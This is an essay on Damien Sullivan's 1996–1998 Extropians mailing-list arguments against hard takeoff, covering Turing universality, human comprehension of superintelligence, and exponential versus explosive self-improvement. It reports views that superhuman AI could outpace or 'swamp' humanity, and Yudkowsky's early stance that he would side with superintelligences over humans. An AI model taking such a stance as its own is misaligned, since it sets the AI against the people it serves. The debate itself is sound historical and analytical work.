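# Damien Sullivan's skepticism of hard takeoff and recursive self-improvement

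## The debate Sullivan joined and the claims he disputed

Damien R. Sullivan took part in the Extropians mailing list, a 1990s email forum for people who expected technology to transform the human condition. In 1996 and again in 1998, he argued there against the strongest form of the idea that an artificial intelligence able to improve its own design would soon become something no human could understand. Several of the list's best-known members found this idea compelling. His main opponent was Eliezer Yudkowsky, who later helped found the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

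The idea predated the list. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good reasoned that an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the idea the name the Extropians used, the Singularity. In *Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) compared the coming change to the rise of human life on Earth and said its cause would be the creation of entities with greater-than-human intelligence. He expected the means of creating them to exist within thirty years.

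### The mailing lists

Extropians took their name from "extropy", the opposite of entropy. The philosopher Max More defined extropy as a system's intelligence, order and capacity for improvement. A cover story in The Observer (1995) described the Extropians as a loose association of programmers, philosophy graduates, scientists and libertarians, some crammed into an apartment in Culver City, California. More's Extropy Institute ran their mailing list. According to *An interactive version of the extropians mailing list*, about 2,000 people sent it some 130,000 messages over roughly eight years. A successor list then continued the discussion. Yudkowsky (1999) wrote in *LIST: Singularitarians* that members' favourite topics on the original list were spectacular technology, impressive feats of reasoning, anarcho-capitalist ethics and policy in the remote future. He also reported a recurring complaint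 that members talked too little about what to do now.

Yudkowsky later started a narrower list, SL4 ("Shock Level Four"), whose first message dates from 6 February 2000 according to Issa Rice's *Timeline of the rationality community*. One member recalls in *My Recollection of How This All Got Started* that Yudkowsky thought most people cannot reason coherently about technology too many "shock levels" beyond what they already know, and that he split SL4 off from Extropians to discuss the most shocking material. In *SL4 chat on Sat 5:30PM EST*, Yudkowsky (2002) called it a "topic focus" list rather than a "free speech" list, with moderation that favoured advanced topics over the basics. The same member recalls that Yudkowsky argued on SL4 that a general AI would be dangerous by default. Yudkowsky had been much more optimistic in his exchanges with Sullivan, all of which took place on Extropians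 before SL4 existed.

### Sullivan on the list

Sullivan wrote from an address at the California Institute of Technology (Caltech). In 1996 he posted as "Twirlip of Greymist" and signed with his real name. The pseudonym echoes Twirlip of the Mists, who sends odd messages to a galactic newsgroup in Vinge's novel *A Fire Upon the Deep*. Sullivan was already arguing about the Singularity on 1 December 1996, thirteen days after Yudkowsky wrote the first version of his essay "Staring into the Singularity". In his post that day, *Re: Extropian Form Letter* (Twirlip of Greymist, 1996), he suggested that the word might be a poetic term, no more rigorous than "sunrise".

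Sullivan's side of the argument is recorded in a handful of texts. Mirrors of the list's archive preserve his posts of 1, 3 and 9 December 1996 and one of 22 July 1998. The economist Robin Hanson included two more, from 13 and 18 September 1998, in a selection of fifteen posts he published on the web. Sullivan also wrote an essay for the list in answer to Yudkowsky and later kept it on his Caltech pages. When Hanson (1998), in *Re: The Singularity*, pointed other members to an essay there, Sullivan replied that he had forgotten about it and that, after two years, he was not even ashamed of it. The Australian writer Damien Broderick posted to the same list, so a reply to "Damien" in the archive may address either man.

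### The terms of the argument

Vinge used "Singularity" to mean the point at which smarter-than-human intelligence makes further progress qualitatively harder for humans to foresee or understand. He borrowed the word from physics and mathematics, where it marks the place where a smooth, simple model fails and a more complicated description is needed. He denied that anything had to become infinite. List members also took the word "Power" from his fiction to mean a being far more intelligent than any human.

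A Power might grow out of software through recursive self-improvement, in which an AI improves its own design and each improvement helps it make the next. Yudkowsky calls a program designed to do this a "seed AI". It may be less capable than a human at first.

A hard takeoff is a rise from roughly human-level AI to vastly superhuman AI too fast for people to react, and a soft takeoff is a gradual one. In a local takeoff, one system or project outgrows the rest of the world by itself. The speed of a takeoff doesn't determine whether it is local. Many projects might improve sharply together within a week, or a single one might pull away from the others over decades.

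Growth is exponential when its doubling time stays constant, and explosive when its doubling time keeps shrinking. Something that doubles every year takes ten years to double ten times. If the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before, the doubling times (1 + ½ + ¼ + …) add up to two years, so in theory the quantity passes every finite limit within two years. This need not happen if the doubling times shrink more slowly. Doubling times of 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … of a year add up without limit, so the quantity outgrows any exponential but never becomes infinite in a finite time.

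In the theory of computation, a universal Turing machine is an idealised computer that can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. It follows a description of the other machine step by step, so a slow computer with enough memory can reproduce whatever a fast one does.

### Hanson's discussion of 1998

Most of these ideas came together in 1998, when Hanson tried to organise a proper examination of Vinge's concept. He complained that conversations about the Singularity ranged so widely that they rarely stayed on any topic long enough to test it. According to Hanson's *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he drew up a list of 34 people, including himself, Sullivan, Yudkowsky and much better-known figures such as Marvin Minsky, Freeman Dyson and I. J. Good. Thirteen of them sent comments, and Vinge responded. The discussion then moved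 to the Extropians list, where anyone could join in from 6 to 20 September.

Sullivan and Yudkowsky were both among the thirteen. Sullivan contributed the essay he had written against Yudkowsky, who had claimed that Powers could solve the "First Cause", the question of why anything exists. In a brief reply to Sullivan, Vinge conceded that he did not expect superhumans to work out first causes or compute effectively with infinite numbers, though such feats no longer seemed starkly impossible to him. On this point, Sullivan disagreed more with Yudkowsky's version of the Singularity than with Vinge's. Vinge kept his intuition that superhuman minds would be unknowable, but granted that he had no killer argument for it.

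Hanson had wanted everyone to examine Vinge's concept because "Singularity" had come to mean so many different things to different people. Yudkowsky rejected this restriction. In his post *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, he told Hanson that Vinge had noticed the Singularity, not invented it, and that his own question was about "Earth's" Singularity. Then on 16 September Vinge reduced his position to two claims and treated everything else as scenario. He claimed that superhuman intelligence was a plausible result of continued technical progress, and that progress after it would be qualitatively less understandable than progress before. He thought the most likely outcome was a very hard takeoff, and the second most likely was no Singularity at all, because programmers would never learn to manage complexity. Hanson conceded defeat the same day. He had assumed that Vinge had a specific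 analysis to defend, and he now concluded that the word meant little more than big changes once superhumans arrive.

On the list, the detailed case for a sudden leap therefore came mostly from Yudkowsky. *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept* (Brin, Broderick and colleagues, 2013) reprinted eight of the comments but left out both Yudkowsky's and Sullivan's, so readers who know the discussion only in book form will miss the exchange.

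### Yudkowsky's case

In his comment on Vinge, Yudkowsky treated positive feedback as the defining feature of the Singularity and divided the process into two stages. The slower stage, which he called "Horizon", begins when the first transhuman, or a specialist with transhuman ability in at least one field, starts to complicate history. Better technology raises intelligence, which in turn produces better technology. This loop still depends on people, laboratories and societies, and Yudkowsky thought the stage could last a generation.

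The second stage, "Transcend", follows once somebody writes a seed AI. Smarter minds then build still smarter ones, which rebuild themselves, all within software. No step has to wait for a human to learn something or a factory to make something, so Yudkowsky suggested that the whole process might take "a fraction of a second". He also thought that each improvement changes the rate of improvement, so past rates of progress are a poor guide to future ones.

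The seed also did not have to match a human being. "An acorn is not a tree", he wrote, and sceptics who doubted that anyone could program a human-equivalent mind were doubting something the argument did not require. Programmers could also copy from DNA, watch developing brains or, if silicon turned out to lack something essential, build the machine from human neurons. If ordinary humans still failed, enhanced ones might succeed.

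The comment was limited to 1,500 words and contains more assertion than argument. Yudkowsky (1998), in *Singularity Analysis*, supplied some of the missing reasoning in reply to Max More, who accepted human-level AI but doubted that superintelligence would quickly follow. Yudkowsky answered that a program with every human ability would already be well past human level, because it would combine conscious thought with a computer's speed. He asked readers to imagine the chess champion Garry Kasparov merged with Deep Blue, the machine that beat him. This Kasparov would wonder how to get a queen onto a certain square, blink, and find a million moves already examined. An AI might likewise have a "codic cortex", a faculty that perceives program code as directly as the human visual cortex perceives shapes. Such a mind would write far better software than its makers had, and the obvious place to start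 would be its own code. Yudkowsky guessed that the last serious obstacle would come earlier, when the program had to understand its own architecture, though he attached "no great force" to that guess.

This is a serious argument about mechanism, and the feedback loop is its strongest part. The timings are less well supported. Yudkowsky wrote that coding a seed AI "usually" takes under a year and that Singularities happen "throughout the cosmos", but he had no sample of civilisations to generalise from. He acknowledged this when he explained that he was calling his claims facts because English had no word for "informed guess".

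He was more careful about dates. The T-shirts he had made read "Singularity 2005", which he called a target date, not a prediction. His estimate was the same as Vinge's, between 2005 and 2030, although he would not have been surprised if it had happened the next day. He said he would have given a 5% chance of a Singularity when Douglas Lenat first ran EURISKO, an early AI program that revised its own rules of thumb.

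Yudkowsky also believed that the Singularity was good and that nothing short of extinction could prevent it. He thought superintelligences would be better than humans at working out what is ultimately right, and he would side with them over humanity if he had to choose. Vinge felt a strong emotional pull toward these ideas and distrusted them for that reason. He noted that many of the most persuasive ideologies have told their followers that something is both desirable and inevitable, whether or not it was true.

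### What Sullivan accepted and what he rejected

Sullivan accepted parts of this picture. He started from strong AI, the thesis that a suitably programmed computer can have a mind, and used it to argue against Yudkowsky's conclusion. In *Re: The Singularity*, Sullivan (1998) accepted superintelligences that would be "bigger and faster, but understandable", such as the Minds of Iain M. Banks's Culture novels. In his essay, he allowed that beings who think a thousand times faster than humans could arise and "swamp us all", though he considered this neither inevitable nor entirely likely. *Re: Singularity-worship* (Twirlip of Greymist, 1996) describes an event he would have called a Singularity, in which someone turns the Earth into grey goo, organises the goo into a new brain for himself and uses it to solve a game of FreeCell. He rejected only the "super-strong Singularity", in which Powers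 think on a level that humans "utterly cannot comprehend", as he explained six days later in a second *Re: Singularity-worship* (Twirlip of Greymist, 1996). He did not claim to be certain, and admitted that he lacked the mathematics to appreciate a proof if one existed, but he said that he could not see how Yudkowsky could be so sure either.

The two also argued about ethics. In 1996 Yudkowsky believed that life probably had a meaning independent of any observer, that a Power would discover it, and that the discovery would make the Power behave ethically. If human lives turned out to have no such meaning, he would not, ethically speaking, mind if Powers ground people up for spare atoms. Twirlip of Greymist answered "I care" and asked how anyone could know that a Power would be ethical after finding a meaning that nobody had yet identified.

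Sullivan and Yudkowsky disagreed about three claims concerning the future of AI. Sullivan held that humans could in principle understand anything a Power produced, because a person with enough time and memory can carry out any computation, whereas Yudkowsky thought the human brain was too small to grasp the result. Sullivan agreed that computers help to design better computers, but he saw no reason why the growth should be explosive, since it might just be exponential. Yudkowsky expected a single seed AI to leave the existing world behind almost at once, but Sullivan expected the people at the leading edge of progress to keep up and most of humanity to be able to follow.

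## Could humans understand what a self-improving AI becomes?

Sullivan based his confidence in human understanding on strong AI. He argued that if thought is computation, a human acting as a universal Turing machine can follow any thought a Power has. He made most of this case in the essay he sent to the list on 29 November 1996, and he defended it there in December 1996 and July 1998, and on Usenet in 2005.

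### The argument from universal machines

Sullivan (1996), in *PHIL*, quoted the claim that the Powers are "beyond our ability to comprehend". He allowed that this was possible, but said he had seen nothing to make it more than religious faith. He explained his doubt with a picture from Douglas Hofstadter's *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, in which a square contains all truths and a branching tree inside it contains the ones that a mechanical procedure can list. Sullivan let the tree represent everything humans have learned. In his view, a newborn Power might find every branch obvious and quickly explore several more layers, but it would still be inside the square, and a broad-minded human with enough time might well learn those layers too.

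Sullivan also argued from physics. After Newton, people thought of the universe as a clock, and more recently as a computer, which he considered just a more complicated clock, with some randomness added by quantum mechanics. Since many people can act as universal Turing machines, he found it hard to see how such a universe could produce a problem that humans could not comprehend, "apart from existence" itself. Powers might think faster, or hold ideas with more parts than a human can remember, but he compared these advantages to the difference between a Pentium and the much older 8086 processor, or between 16 megabytes of memory and 4 kilobytes. A difference in kind would be like the one between any computer and a wristwatch, and he saw no evidence of one above the human level. His "very vague thesis" was that all undamaged humans and other sentient beings "share the same area of comprehensibility",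 though he added that he might never know if he was wrong.

In July 1998 Sullivan made the link to AI explicit. *Incomprehensible Minds* (Hanson, 1998) quotes his complaint about the "magical SI", or superintelligence. He objected that its supporters rely on the Church–Turing thesis, the principle that a Turing machine can carry out any step-by-step procedure, and then assume that the resulting AI does something no Turing machine can. When another member asked him to explain, he replied, "if the computer can emulate me, I can emulate the computer." The rest of that post was more tentative. He had forgotten exactly what the proofs in this area state, called the opposing view only "slightly incoherent", and noted that the human must not run out of memory.

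Eugene Leitl (1998), the member who had asked, pointed out that insects perceive vastly more than viroids, which are infectious pieces of genetic material simpler than any virus. He thought it presumptuous to assume that similar increases could not put something above "the bipedal ape". Sullivan answered that it was no more presumptuous than assuming that no future programming language will be able to compute more than present ones can.

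### BlooP, FlooP and GlooP

That answer depends on three languages from Hofstadter's book. In BlooP, every loop must have a limit on its repetitions set before it starts, so every program eventually finishes. FlooP doesn't require this limit, so a program can keep searching until it finds a result, and may run forever if there is none.

FlooP can compute functions that BlooP cannot. Suppose someone numbers all the BlooP programs that turn one whole number into another, then defines a new function that takes any number n, runs program n on n, and adds 1 to the result. This function differs from each program n on the input n, so no BlooP program computes it, but a FlooP program can. The same method doesn't produce a function beyond FlooP's reach, because some FlooP programs never finish and so give no result to add 1 to, and no program can reliably identify those in advance. GlooP, an imaginary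 language that would surpass FlooP as FlooP surpasses BlooP, cannot exist if the Church–Turing thesis is true.

Writing as Twirlip of Greymist on 3 December 1996, Sullivan applied this to Yudkowsky, who had called himself an incomplete human and described his awe at Hofstadter's book. Sullivan suggested that Yudkowsky was like BlooP, rightly admiring FlooP but then wrongly imagining a GlooP far beyond it. A real gap between damaged and undamaged minds does not prove that there is another gap above undamaged minds, since the curve "could plateau at some universal point".

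Sullivan used the same idea against comparisons with animals. Six days later, he wrote that a dog could run for a billion years without achieving human thought. Much later, in *Which Singularity Don't You Want?*, Sullivan (2005) added that dogs aren't much good at understanding each other either, in the sense people mean. They lack something that humans have, so their failure to understand humans does not show that humans would fail to understand a Power.

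This is a good reply to Leitl's ladder of species. Computing power does have a ceiling of the kind Sullivan described, and the existence of lower rungs doesn't prove there is a higher one. Leitl's other objection was closer to a definition. He wrote that if he could understand a superintelligence in any meaningful way, it would not be one, or he would be its peer. That makes Sullivan wrong by definition, but it doesn't establish whether such a being could exist.

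### Inventing and comprehending

Yudkowsky first answered Sullivan's essay the day after it appeared. He imagined a man who had lost his visual cortex and could no longer picture a two-dimensional space or remember what seeing was like. The man could understand an Escher picture only intellectually, as a puzzle about which constraints fit together. Yudkowsky suggested that a Power might likewise casually invent something that a human with unlimited memory would need billions of lifetimes to understand, and even then only distantly, as someone might trace the activity of the visual cortex one neuron at a time. He said it was too early to discuss things that would be totally incomprehensible.

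Yudkowsky also gave Sullivan some useful vocabulary. In "Staring into the Singularity", he had defined smartness by what a mind finds obvious, finds obvious in retrospect, can invent and can comprehend. He compared the gap between inventing and comprehending to the gap between P and NP in complexity theory. Roughly, P contains the problems a computer can solve quickly, and NP contains those whose solutions it can check quickly. A completed sudoku takes a minute to check, though finding the solution may take an hour.

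Sullivan thanked him for the terms and used them to restate his own view: future minds could be far better at inventing, but humans could still understand the results, "at least in theory at worst". The comparison with NP also shows how this view could be wrong. A problem belongs to NP only if its solutions come with a short proof that a computer can check, and many true answers may have no such proof. For example, the claim that White can force a win from a certain chess position might depend on millions of lines of play, with no simpler reason. A human could check any one of those lines without learning why White wins.

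Yudkowsky replied on 3 December with a model of a mind one step above the human, a step he called a "Perceptual Transcend". The new mind would find obvious anything the old one could invent, and obvious in retrospect anything the old one could comprehend. Its basic units would be the structures that people now assemble from simpler concepts, so it would take in all human knowledge at once, as people take in a picture. Yudkowsky thought enough computing power would make this fairly easy to engineer, though he admitted he had thought of it in about thirty seconds. He left open whether wholly new kinds of thought would follow. He wrote that human brains could simulate the new basic units only "through billions of years of labor", which made Turing-equivalence "practically irrelevant". He considered Sullivan's denial of the Singularity "pure faith", the same charge Sullivan had made against him.

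Twirlip of Greymist answered this reply on 9 December, "You've just conceded my points, or I've never understood yours". He argued that if humans could simulate a Power at all, the Power was not on a level closed to them. He granted that equivalence between a human and a brain a thousand kilometres across might not matter in practice, but held that it mattered in theory. He even thought humans could invent whatever the Power invented, although that would take longer still.

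By this point Sullivan and Yudkowsky were using different standards. Sullivan asked whether humans could understand such an AI in principle, while Yudkowsky asked whether anyone ever would in practice. Something that took a billion years of work to understand would count as understandable by Sullivan's standard but not by Yudkowsky's.

Their 1996 exchange ended there. Yudkowsky posted again about five hours later, but to answer another member, John K Clark, who wanted to know about the First Cause and the nature of causality. Yudkowsky told Clark to ask his remaining philosophical questions again in six months. Clark (1996) persisted, asking in *Singularity-worship*, for what he said was the third time, how causality as a mind perceives it differs from causality in a computer.

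Whether humans could understand such an AI also bears on Sullivan's argument. On 11 December Yudkowsky agreed that human causal reasoning would run on a Turing machine, but said this did not explain how the reasoning works. Knowing that a universal machine could run it would not help anyone build it. Clark (1996) replied the next day that no finite mind can fully understand itself, because it would need a complete internal model of itself, which would have to include a model of that model, and so on without end. If Clark is right, this limits Powers too. But the argument proves less than Clark thought, because a program can contain a complete description of its own code, and understanding something seldom requires a replica of every part.

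### The complexity barrier

Yudkowsky replied to Sullivan in 1998, in the section of *Singularity Analysis* on what he called the complexity barrier. He took Sullivan to mean that a human can understand any computable process, if necessary by simulating it with pencil and paper, even if that would take more than a billion lifetimes. Yudkowsky called this theory "flat wrong" as mathematics, though he considered that much better than "not even wrong".

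Yudkowsky's counterexample is a process whose output no Turing machine with fewer than a quintillion (10¹⁸) states can produce. A state is one of the conditions the machine can be in, and the machine needs rules for each of them. The human brain has about 10¹⁴ synapses, or connections between neurons, so the machine has at least ten thousand states for every synapse. Yudkowsky agreed that a person with unlimited time and storage could carry out the steps, but he argued that the brain could represent only tiny pieces of the process and never its behaviour as a whole.

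Whether this refutes Sullivan depends on whether understanding can rely on external memory. Sullivan had already mentioned "ideas we don't have the memory to hold the parts of" and treated them as a matter of degree. People do rely on paper for much of what they understand. A mathematician, for example, can check a long proof line by line without holding it all in mind. But understanding the proof also requires some idea of why it works, and the mathematician must be able to hold that idea in mind. Paper therefore helps only if someone can eventually condense the material into something a person can grasp.

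The quintillion-state machine is a strange test of this ability, because Yudkowsky defined it so that nobody could describe it completely in a much shorter form. Such a description would give a smaller machine with the same output. A Power could store the whole table and might notice patterns that no human would, but it would have no short theory of the whole either. Yudkowsky himself questioned whether a real Singularity would involve that much information.

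His next argument, which does not depend on large numbers, was that a sufficiently smart posthuman could write a short program so dense that a human could read the code but not grasp the important facts about it. People might not understand even a model with a few dozen parts if too many properties interacted on too many levels. This argument is more plausible than the first, but harder to test. People do expand what they can understand by learning to treat a complicated structure as one unit, as a fluent reader sees words rather than separate letters, but neither man had a way to measure how far this can go.

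### Simulating a mind and understanding it

The strongest objection to Sullivan is that a person could carry out a computation with pencil and paper without understanding it. Yudkowsky wrote that someone could train a dog to push a Turing machine's tokens around, but the dog would not understand them. Similarly, if he simulated all of another person's neurons by hand, he would "probably never catch a glimpse" of that person's high-level thoughts.

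Simulating a mind does not bring understanding of it, though Sullivan's argument requires that it does. Some universal Turing machines have fewer than thirty rules. If following such rules were enough for understanding, a device simple enough to describe on an index card would understand everything that any human or Power could think. Sullivan's own premise, that thought is computation, makes the problem worse. If a person simulated a Power perfectly by hand, the process might well produce the Power's thoughts, but those thoughts would belong to the whole process of marks and rules, and the person would only be carrying out its steps, as neurons do in a brain.

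The trained dog also undermines Sullivan's contrast between dogs and people. With enough tokens and patience, the dog would be as universal as the man with the pencil, so universality cannot be what dogs lack. They more likely lack the ability to notice a pattern, form a concept of it and reason with the concept. Sullivan hinted at this in a note he later added to his essay, which says that humans can abstract beyond the numbers built into their brains and dogs can't. He might be right that any mind with this ability can eventually understand anything, but this is a conjecture about psychology that Turing did not prove.

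Simulation isn't necessary for understanding, either, and it may not always be possible. The physicist Michael Nielsen (1998) objected that two computers able to compute the same things may need very different resources to do so. A quantum computer works with qubits, the quantum counterpart of bits, and an ordinary computer may need up to 2ⁿ numbers to describe n of them. For 300 qubits that is about 10⁹⁰ numbers, more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Nielsen concluded that no brain or classical computer in our universe could follow such a machine step by step, an argument he called plausible but not watertight. If he is right, it would be physically impossible to meet Sullivan's condition about not running out of memory.

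Hanson asked whether this was the kind of incomprehensibility that mattered. Nielsen said it wasn't, although he still thought his example invalidated Sullivan's thesis. He pointed to Peter Shor's method for factoring large numbers on a quantum computer. Humans cannot follow in detail what the machine would do, but Shor invented the method and proved that it works. Nielsen compared this to thermodynamics, which describes systems whose detailed mechanics nobody can follow, and hoped for a similar abstract theory of superintelligent behaviour.

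Shor's algorithm supports Sullivan's conclusion better than his own argument does, because it shows how people can understand a process far too large for them to simulate. But the example favors his conclusion, because a human devised the algorithm and so had the explanation from the start, while a Power's inventions might come without an explanation.

Hanson sided with Sullivan. He admitted that he had been "seduced by the apparent generality of human language and computation abilities", and he thought that enough people with enough time could understand just about anything important. He argued that if the important concepts were beyond human minds, the sciences of mind must have failed terribly, yet they had already produced many useful ways to classify the minds of humans, animals and computers. That record is encouraging, but it covers only minds at or below the human level.

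Vinge's brief reply to Sullivan did not address the Turing machines, but he said more to Hanson. His intuition still favoured unknowable superhumans, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a "more level-headed view" increasingly plausible. In this view, the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind, while a vast unconscious part gave it extraordinarily good intuition. People might then be able to follow its conscious decisions without knowing where its hunches came from, just as they often do not know where their own hunches come from.

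### Understanding too late

Sullivan also objected to his opponents' conflating prediction with understanding. Leitl had called the Singularity a prediction horizon. Sullivan answered that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. He read Vinge as worrying that people would be unable even to imagine the possibilities. Sullivan thought they could imagine a great many, and that whatever happened could very likely be explained afterwards. In 2005 he conceded that humans might understand a posthuman world but be unable to create one, and that they might not understand it quickly enough to keep up.

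This last qualification matters because universality doesn't guarantee speed. Suppose a person works through one step of a program every second without stopping. A computer that runs a billion steps per second does in one second what takes this person about 32 years. At 10¹⁵ steps per second, the person needs about 32 million years. Sullivan's own example was an 8086 trying to break codes that a far newer processor changes every day. Its solutions would be correct but obsolete by the time it found them. He also conceded that much faster minds might swamp humanity, so he could be right about comprehension even if a hard takeoff happened. The speed of a takeoff depends on how much each improvement in an AI speeds up the next, which computability theory doesn't cover.

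## Would self-improvement be explosive or only exponential?

In 1996 Yudkowsky gave the Extropians a simple reason to expect a sudden leap. He started from Moore's Law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip, and roughly its computing power, doubles about every two years. He argued that if computers did the research themselves, computing power would double every two *subjective* years, meaning years as the researchers experience them. Faster researchers would get through those years sooner. Hanson objected that computing power is not the same as smartness. Two weeks later Sullivan warned Yudkowsky that thoughtful readers might find it silly to extend Moore's Law so far and would then doubt the rest of his case.

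The argument resumed in September 1998, when Hanson remarked that Yudkowsky seemed to be the only member willing to defend "explosive growth", by which Hanson meant sudden and very rapid growth of the world economy. Hanson looked for Yudkowsky's best argument, settled on the Moore's Law scenario, and criticised it on 18 September in a post that appears in *Selected posts from the Vinge singularity discussion* (1998).

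### The Moore's Law scenario

Based on past trends, Yudkowsky expected computers to match human brains around 2035. A group of human-equivalent computers would then take two years to double computer speeds. Running on the faster machines, they would complete the next doubling in one calendar year and the following one in six months. All the remaining doublings would fit into another six months, so computing power would reach infinity four years after the start. Yudkowsky called this projection pessimistic because it assumed the researchers would become faster but no smarter.

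Hanson took the scenario to mean that doubling times shrink in proportion to the computing power at work on the problem, and he compared this with history. If every human brain counts toward that power, it had tripled since 1930 along with the world's population, without a matching change in doubling times. If only the brains of people working on hardware count, he believed that their number had also grown much faster than doubling times had shrunk, though he asked whether anyone had figures. He didn't expect that doubling the number of researchers next year would halve the doubling time.

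These objections are strongest against a claim about adding more researchers, but Yudkowsky was describing faster ones. If each step depends on the last, a thousand people cannot do in a day what takes one person three years. One person thinking a thousand times faster could, as long as the work did not have to wait for anything slower. History has no example of such a person, so Hanson's evidence weakens the scenario but does not refute it.

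Sullivan replied to Hanson's post with a different objection. Yudkowsky had credited past progress to "constant, unenhanced minds", but Sullivan pointed out that engineers already used programs to lay out chips and simulate them before they were built. An engineer uses chip C0 to design the faster C1, then uses C1 to design C2, and so on. Sullivan doubted that anyone could build the chips of 1998 without their predecessors, at least not within two years. He thought it might be impossible altogether if a Pentium Pro's design was too much for a human attention span, even with lots of paper. He also thought it misleading to compare all the world's computers with all its brains, because most human thought goes into seeing, hearing, talking and "surviving office politics".

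He then sketched a "crude model" of how thinking had changed. An unaided brain comes up with scenarios, evaluates them and remembers them. People moved some of the remembering onto paper and much of the evaluating onto computers, which left their brains free to come up with ideas. Sullivan called the next step obvious, presumably meaning computers that supply the ideas too, but he didn't see why it would be "explosive, as opposed to exponential".

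If computers had helped to design computers for decades, and growth over those decades was exponential, then the past trend already included some of the feedback that Yudkowsky expected to cause a hard takeoff. Feedback by itself doesn't make growth explosive. In a savings account that pays 5% a year, the interest earns interest, but each doubling of the balance still takes about 14 years.

Yudkowsky answered Hanson about an hour after Sullivan's post. He said he had meant the scenario as an illustration of positive feedback, "not a technical argument", and agreed that it was implausible as it stood, because nothing justified assuming the doublings would continue forever. He still considered it a minimum, because it left out nanotechnology, quantum computing and greater intelligence. Once technology can raise intelligence, he wrote, the rate of progress depends on how far progress has already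 gone. He thought that with as much computing power as a human brain and a Manhattan Project to help him, he could build an AI with transhuman scientific ability within five years, and that the Singularity would follow between an hour and a year later. This was slower than the "fraction of a second" he had suggested in his comment on Vinge.

This doesn't answer Sullivan's point, because the growth of a savings account also depends on how far it has already grown. Hanson told Yudkowsky that he had to defend the scenario against "My & Damien's critiques" if he wanted anyone to accept it as a lower bound. Yudkowsky replied within the hour, but said only that he would offer no equations, since economic equations had never predicted the course of the human race. Six days later Yudkowsky called the Moore's Law argument "fundamentally worthless" and said his main argument was the feedback. He did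 not address Sullivan's point about chips in any of these replies.

### The Transcend Point

Yudkowsky's *Singularity Analysis* presents a more careful model based on power, efficiency and intelligence. Power is the AI's raw computing capacity, and efficiency is how much intelligence it gets from a given amount of power. A more intelligent AI can optimise its own code better, which raises its efficiency and so its intelligence again. Power stays roughly fixed at first because better chips take months to arrive.

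If each gain in intelligence leads to a smaller one, the process "bottlenecks". Suppose the first gain is 10 points and each later gain is 80% of the one before. The total then approaches 50 points but never exceeds it. Yudkowsky's "Transcend Point" is where each gain leads to another that is at least as large, or large enough to keep the process going. A "Singularity Point" comes later, when the AI can also improve its hardware.

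He took seriously the possibility that an AI would stall at human level. Nearly all humans have about the same intelligence, which might indicate a bottleneck for every kind of mind. But he answered that human brains are wired by genes and a developmental process much simpler than human intelligence, so brains have never been able to redesign themselves. He allowed that an AI might stay at human level while computers doubled in power two or three times, which would take ten years at most.

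In the model, self-improvement could stall or keep going, but an AI could pass the Transcend Point and still grow only exponentially. Suppose each round of improvement takes a week and makes the AI 10% more intelligent. The gains get larger and never stop, but the AI's intelligence still takes about seven weeks to double each time. Growth becomes explosive only if the rounds get shorter or the percentage gain per round rises.

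Exponential growth can still be very fast. If each round took a minute, the AI would improve a thousandfold in a little over an hour, with no change in its doubling time. Even if Sullivan is right that growth would be exponential, people could have no time to react.

Hanson kept asking for an argument about rates. Yudkowsky (1998) replied in *AI big wins* that for any reasonable function f, the equation y′ = f(y), where y′ is the rate at which y grows, gives a curve that is "either flat or sharp". His own next example was y′ = y, which gives ordinary exponential growth. He thought y′ = e^y, which makes y reach infinity in a finite time, was more realistic once technology improves intelligence. When Hanson asked why it was more realistic, Yudkowsky agreed that it was as worthless as the Moore's Law argument.

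Hanson replied that the answer depends on the shape of the function relating intelligence to its rate of improvement. Growth is slower than exponential if each extra unit of intelligence adds less to that rate than the one before, and faster than exponential if each adds more, though even then it may still be very slow for a long time. He also argued that a sensible AI would try its easiest and most promising ideas first, which is a reason to expect diminishing returns.

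Yudkowsky welcomed this as the kind of argument he had wanted. He compared the AI to a climber whose arms grow longer with each rung of a ladder, and who either reaches the next rung or hangs there until a human gives him a boost. He argued that human societies advance steadily because they contain many levels of ability, and a genius eventually gets past each obstacle. An AI is more like a single mind, so he expected it to either stall or leap ahead. Hanson answered that other learning processes also generate new ideas as they advance, and that this had rarely produced growth faster than exponential.

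A few months later, the roboticist Hans Moravec worked out how strong the feedback has to be. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (Moravec, 1999), the world's knowledge W grows at the rate 1 + V, where 1 is the steady contribution of humans and V is the contribution of computers. If V equals W, growth is exponential. If V equals W², because knowledge both improves each computer and increases the number of computers, W reaches infinity in a finite time. Moravec found the cases in between hard to solve. Any exponent above 1 also makes W infinite in a finite time, but an exponent of 1.01 takes more than sixty times as long as an exponent of 2.

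In these equations, exponential growth is the boundary between slower and faster kinds, so a slight change in the feedback makes growth slower or faster than exponential. This gives some support to Yudkowsky's "flat or sharp" claim. Sullivan needs a reason why growth would stay exponential after the human brain, the last slow part of the process, has been replaced.

### A step that nobody can speed up

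A fixed delay would provide that reason. Suppose, in an example that is not Sullivan's, that a doubling of computer speed takes 24 months, with 18 spent on thinking and 6 on work that faster thinking cannot shorten, such as building a factory. Each doubling halves the thinking time but does not change the other 6 months.

| Doubling | Months if everything speeds up | Months if 6 stay fixed |
|---|---:|---:|
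| First | 24 | 24 |
| Second | 12 | 15 |
| Third | 6 | 10.5 |
| Fourth | 3 | 8.25 |
| Eventually | approaches 0 | approaches 6 |

With the fixed part, growth speeds up at first, then becomes exponential, with speed doubling every 6 months. After four years, when Yudkowsky's computers would be infinitely fast, these computers have not finished their third doubling. After ten years they are about 16,000 times as fast as when they started, compared with 32 times if every doubling had taken 24 months. Exponential growth at this rate would still transform the world.

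The delay also has to stay fixed. If AI found ways to cut it by 10% at each doubling, all the doublings together would take eight years, and growth would be explosive again until it ran into physical limits. Whether Sullivan was right therefore depends on whether some part of the process still has a fixed delay once AI supplies the ideas. He doesn't argue in his post that it would. He describes how people sped up everything around the brain, but the brain itself stayed at the same speed.

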